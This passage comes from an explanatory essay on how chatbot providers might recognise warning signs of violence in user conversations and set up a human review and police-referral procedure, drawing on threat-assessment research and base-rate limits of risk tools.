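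The psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues described eight warning behaviours in 2012. Five of them could plausibly appear in a chat history:

| Warning behaviour | What it means | How it might look in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | Questions about a building's entrances and when it is full |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause | The same name or grievance in nearly every conversation |
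| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier or as the successor to earlier attackers | Admiration for a past killer's weapons and writings |
| Leakage | Telling someone else about the intention | "I'm going to make them pay" |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is the only option left | Farewell letters, or a date after which nothing matters |

Each of these behaviors can be innocent. A student writing about school shootings will ask about past attackers for weeks, and people going through a divorce may mention one name constantly. Studies that begin with attackers also can't show how many people behaved the same way and never hurt anyone. Telling a chatbot something may not mean the same as telling a friend, since people may use a chatbot to rehearse things they would never say aloud.

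Formal tools for predicting violence have the same difficulty. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results for 24,827 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Of those the tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offence. Violence is far rarer among ordinary chatbot users than in these groups, so a much larger share of the people the tools flagged would be flagged wrongly.

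A reviewer should therefore look for signs that a user's behaviour is changing or that they are preparing to act. Someone who has written violent stories for three years is less worrying than someone who stops writing stories, begins to mention a real school and asks how to get a rifle without a licence. A provider can't interview the user, their family and their teachers as threat assessors can, which is another reason to treat a referral as a request for a proper assessment.

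### A procedure for referrals

A provider needs to settle most of its rules for reporting users to the police before the first urgent case. OpenAI investigates a small number of flagged cases beyond its ordinary review, using structured criteria and help from mental health experts. It hasn't published the criteria in detail.

For cases that aren't emergencies, three people could decide together: a reviewer who has read the history, a specialist in threat assessment, and a lawyer responsible for privacy. Two votes would be enough for a referral. Executives responsible for revenue or publicity shouldn't be able to overrule them, and anyone who does should have to record why. They would consider:

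- how badly someone could be hurt;
- what the user has done besides talk, such as buying a weapon, visiting a place or contacting a victim;
- whether the reviewers can identify a person or place at risk;
- any date, deadline or farewell;
- whether the interest in violence is new or growing;
- the best innocent explanation, and what in the history contradicts it;
- what the police could do with the information.

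These factors shouldn't be combined into a score, because one of them alone can be decisive. For example, a user's statement that a victim is tied up in the next room is enough to justify a report.

| What the reviewers see | Who decides, and how fast | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Violence that may be under way or is likely within a day | One duty officer, within minutes | Calls the emergency services, then sends a written report |
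| Apparent intent with some preparation, but no date | All three, within 24 hours | Refers the user to a police contact, if the law allows it, and suggests an assessment |
| Violent talk with no sign of preparation | A reviewer, within a few days | Makes no referral, directs the user to help and sets a date to look again |

The novelist from the earlier sections would start in the bottom row, if a monitor flagged them at all. If they stopped mentioning the book, kept asking for a lethal dose and described a victim who took the same heart medication as their husband, they would move to the middle row. If they wrote that their husband was drinking the tea now, the duty officer should call an ambulance as well as the police.

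A report to the police should contain the user's own words together with the model's replies, which were missing from the file an officer received in the Zhou case. It should state what the provider doesn't know, such as whether the user has a weapon or is writing fiction, so that the police don't mistake a worry for a fact. It should leave out unrelated conversations about the user's health, politics or sex life.

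The provider should record the cases it didn't refer as well as those it did, including the reasons and any disagreement. It will hear about referrals that led nowhere through complaints, but it may not discover that a decision not to refer was wrong until someone has died. It should also ask the police what they found, although they often won't be able to say. Every few months, an outside specialist should give a sample of referred and unreferred cases the same blind review as bans.
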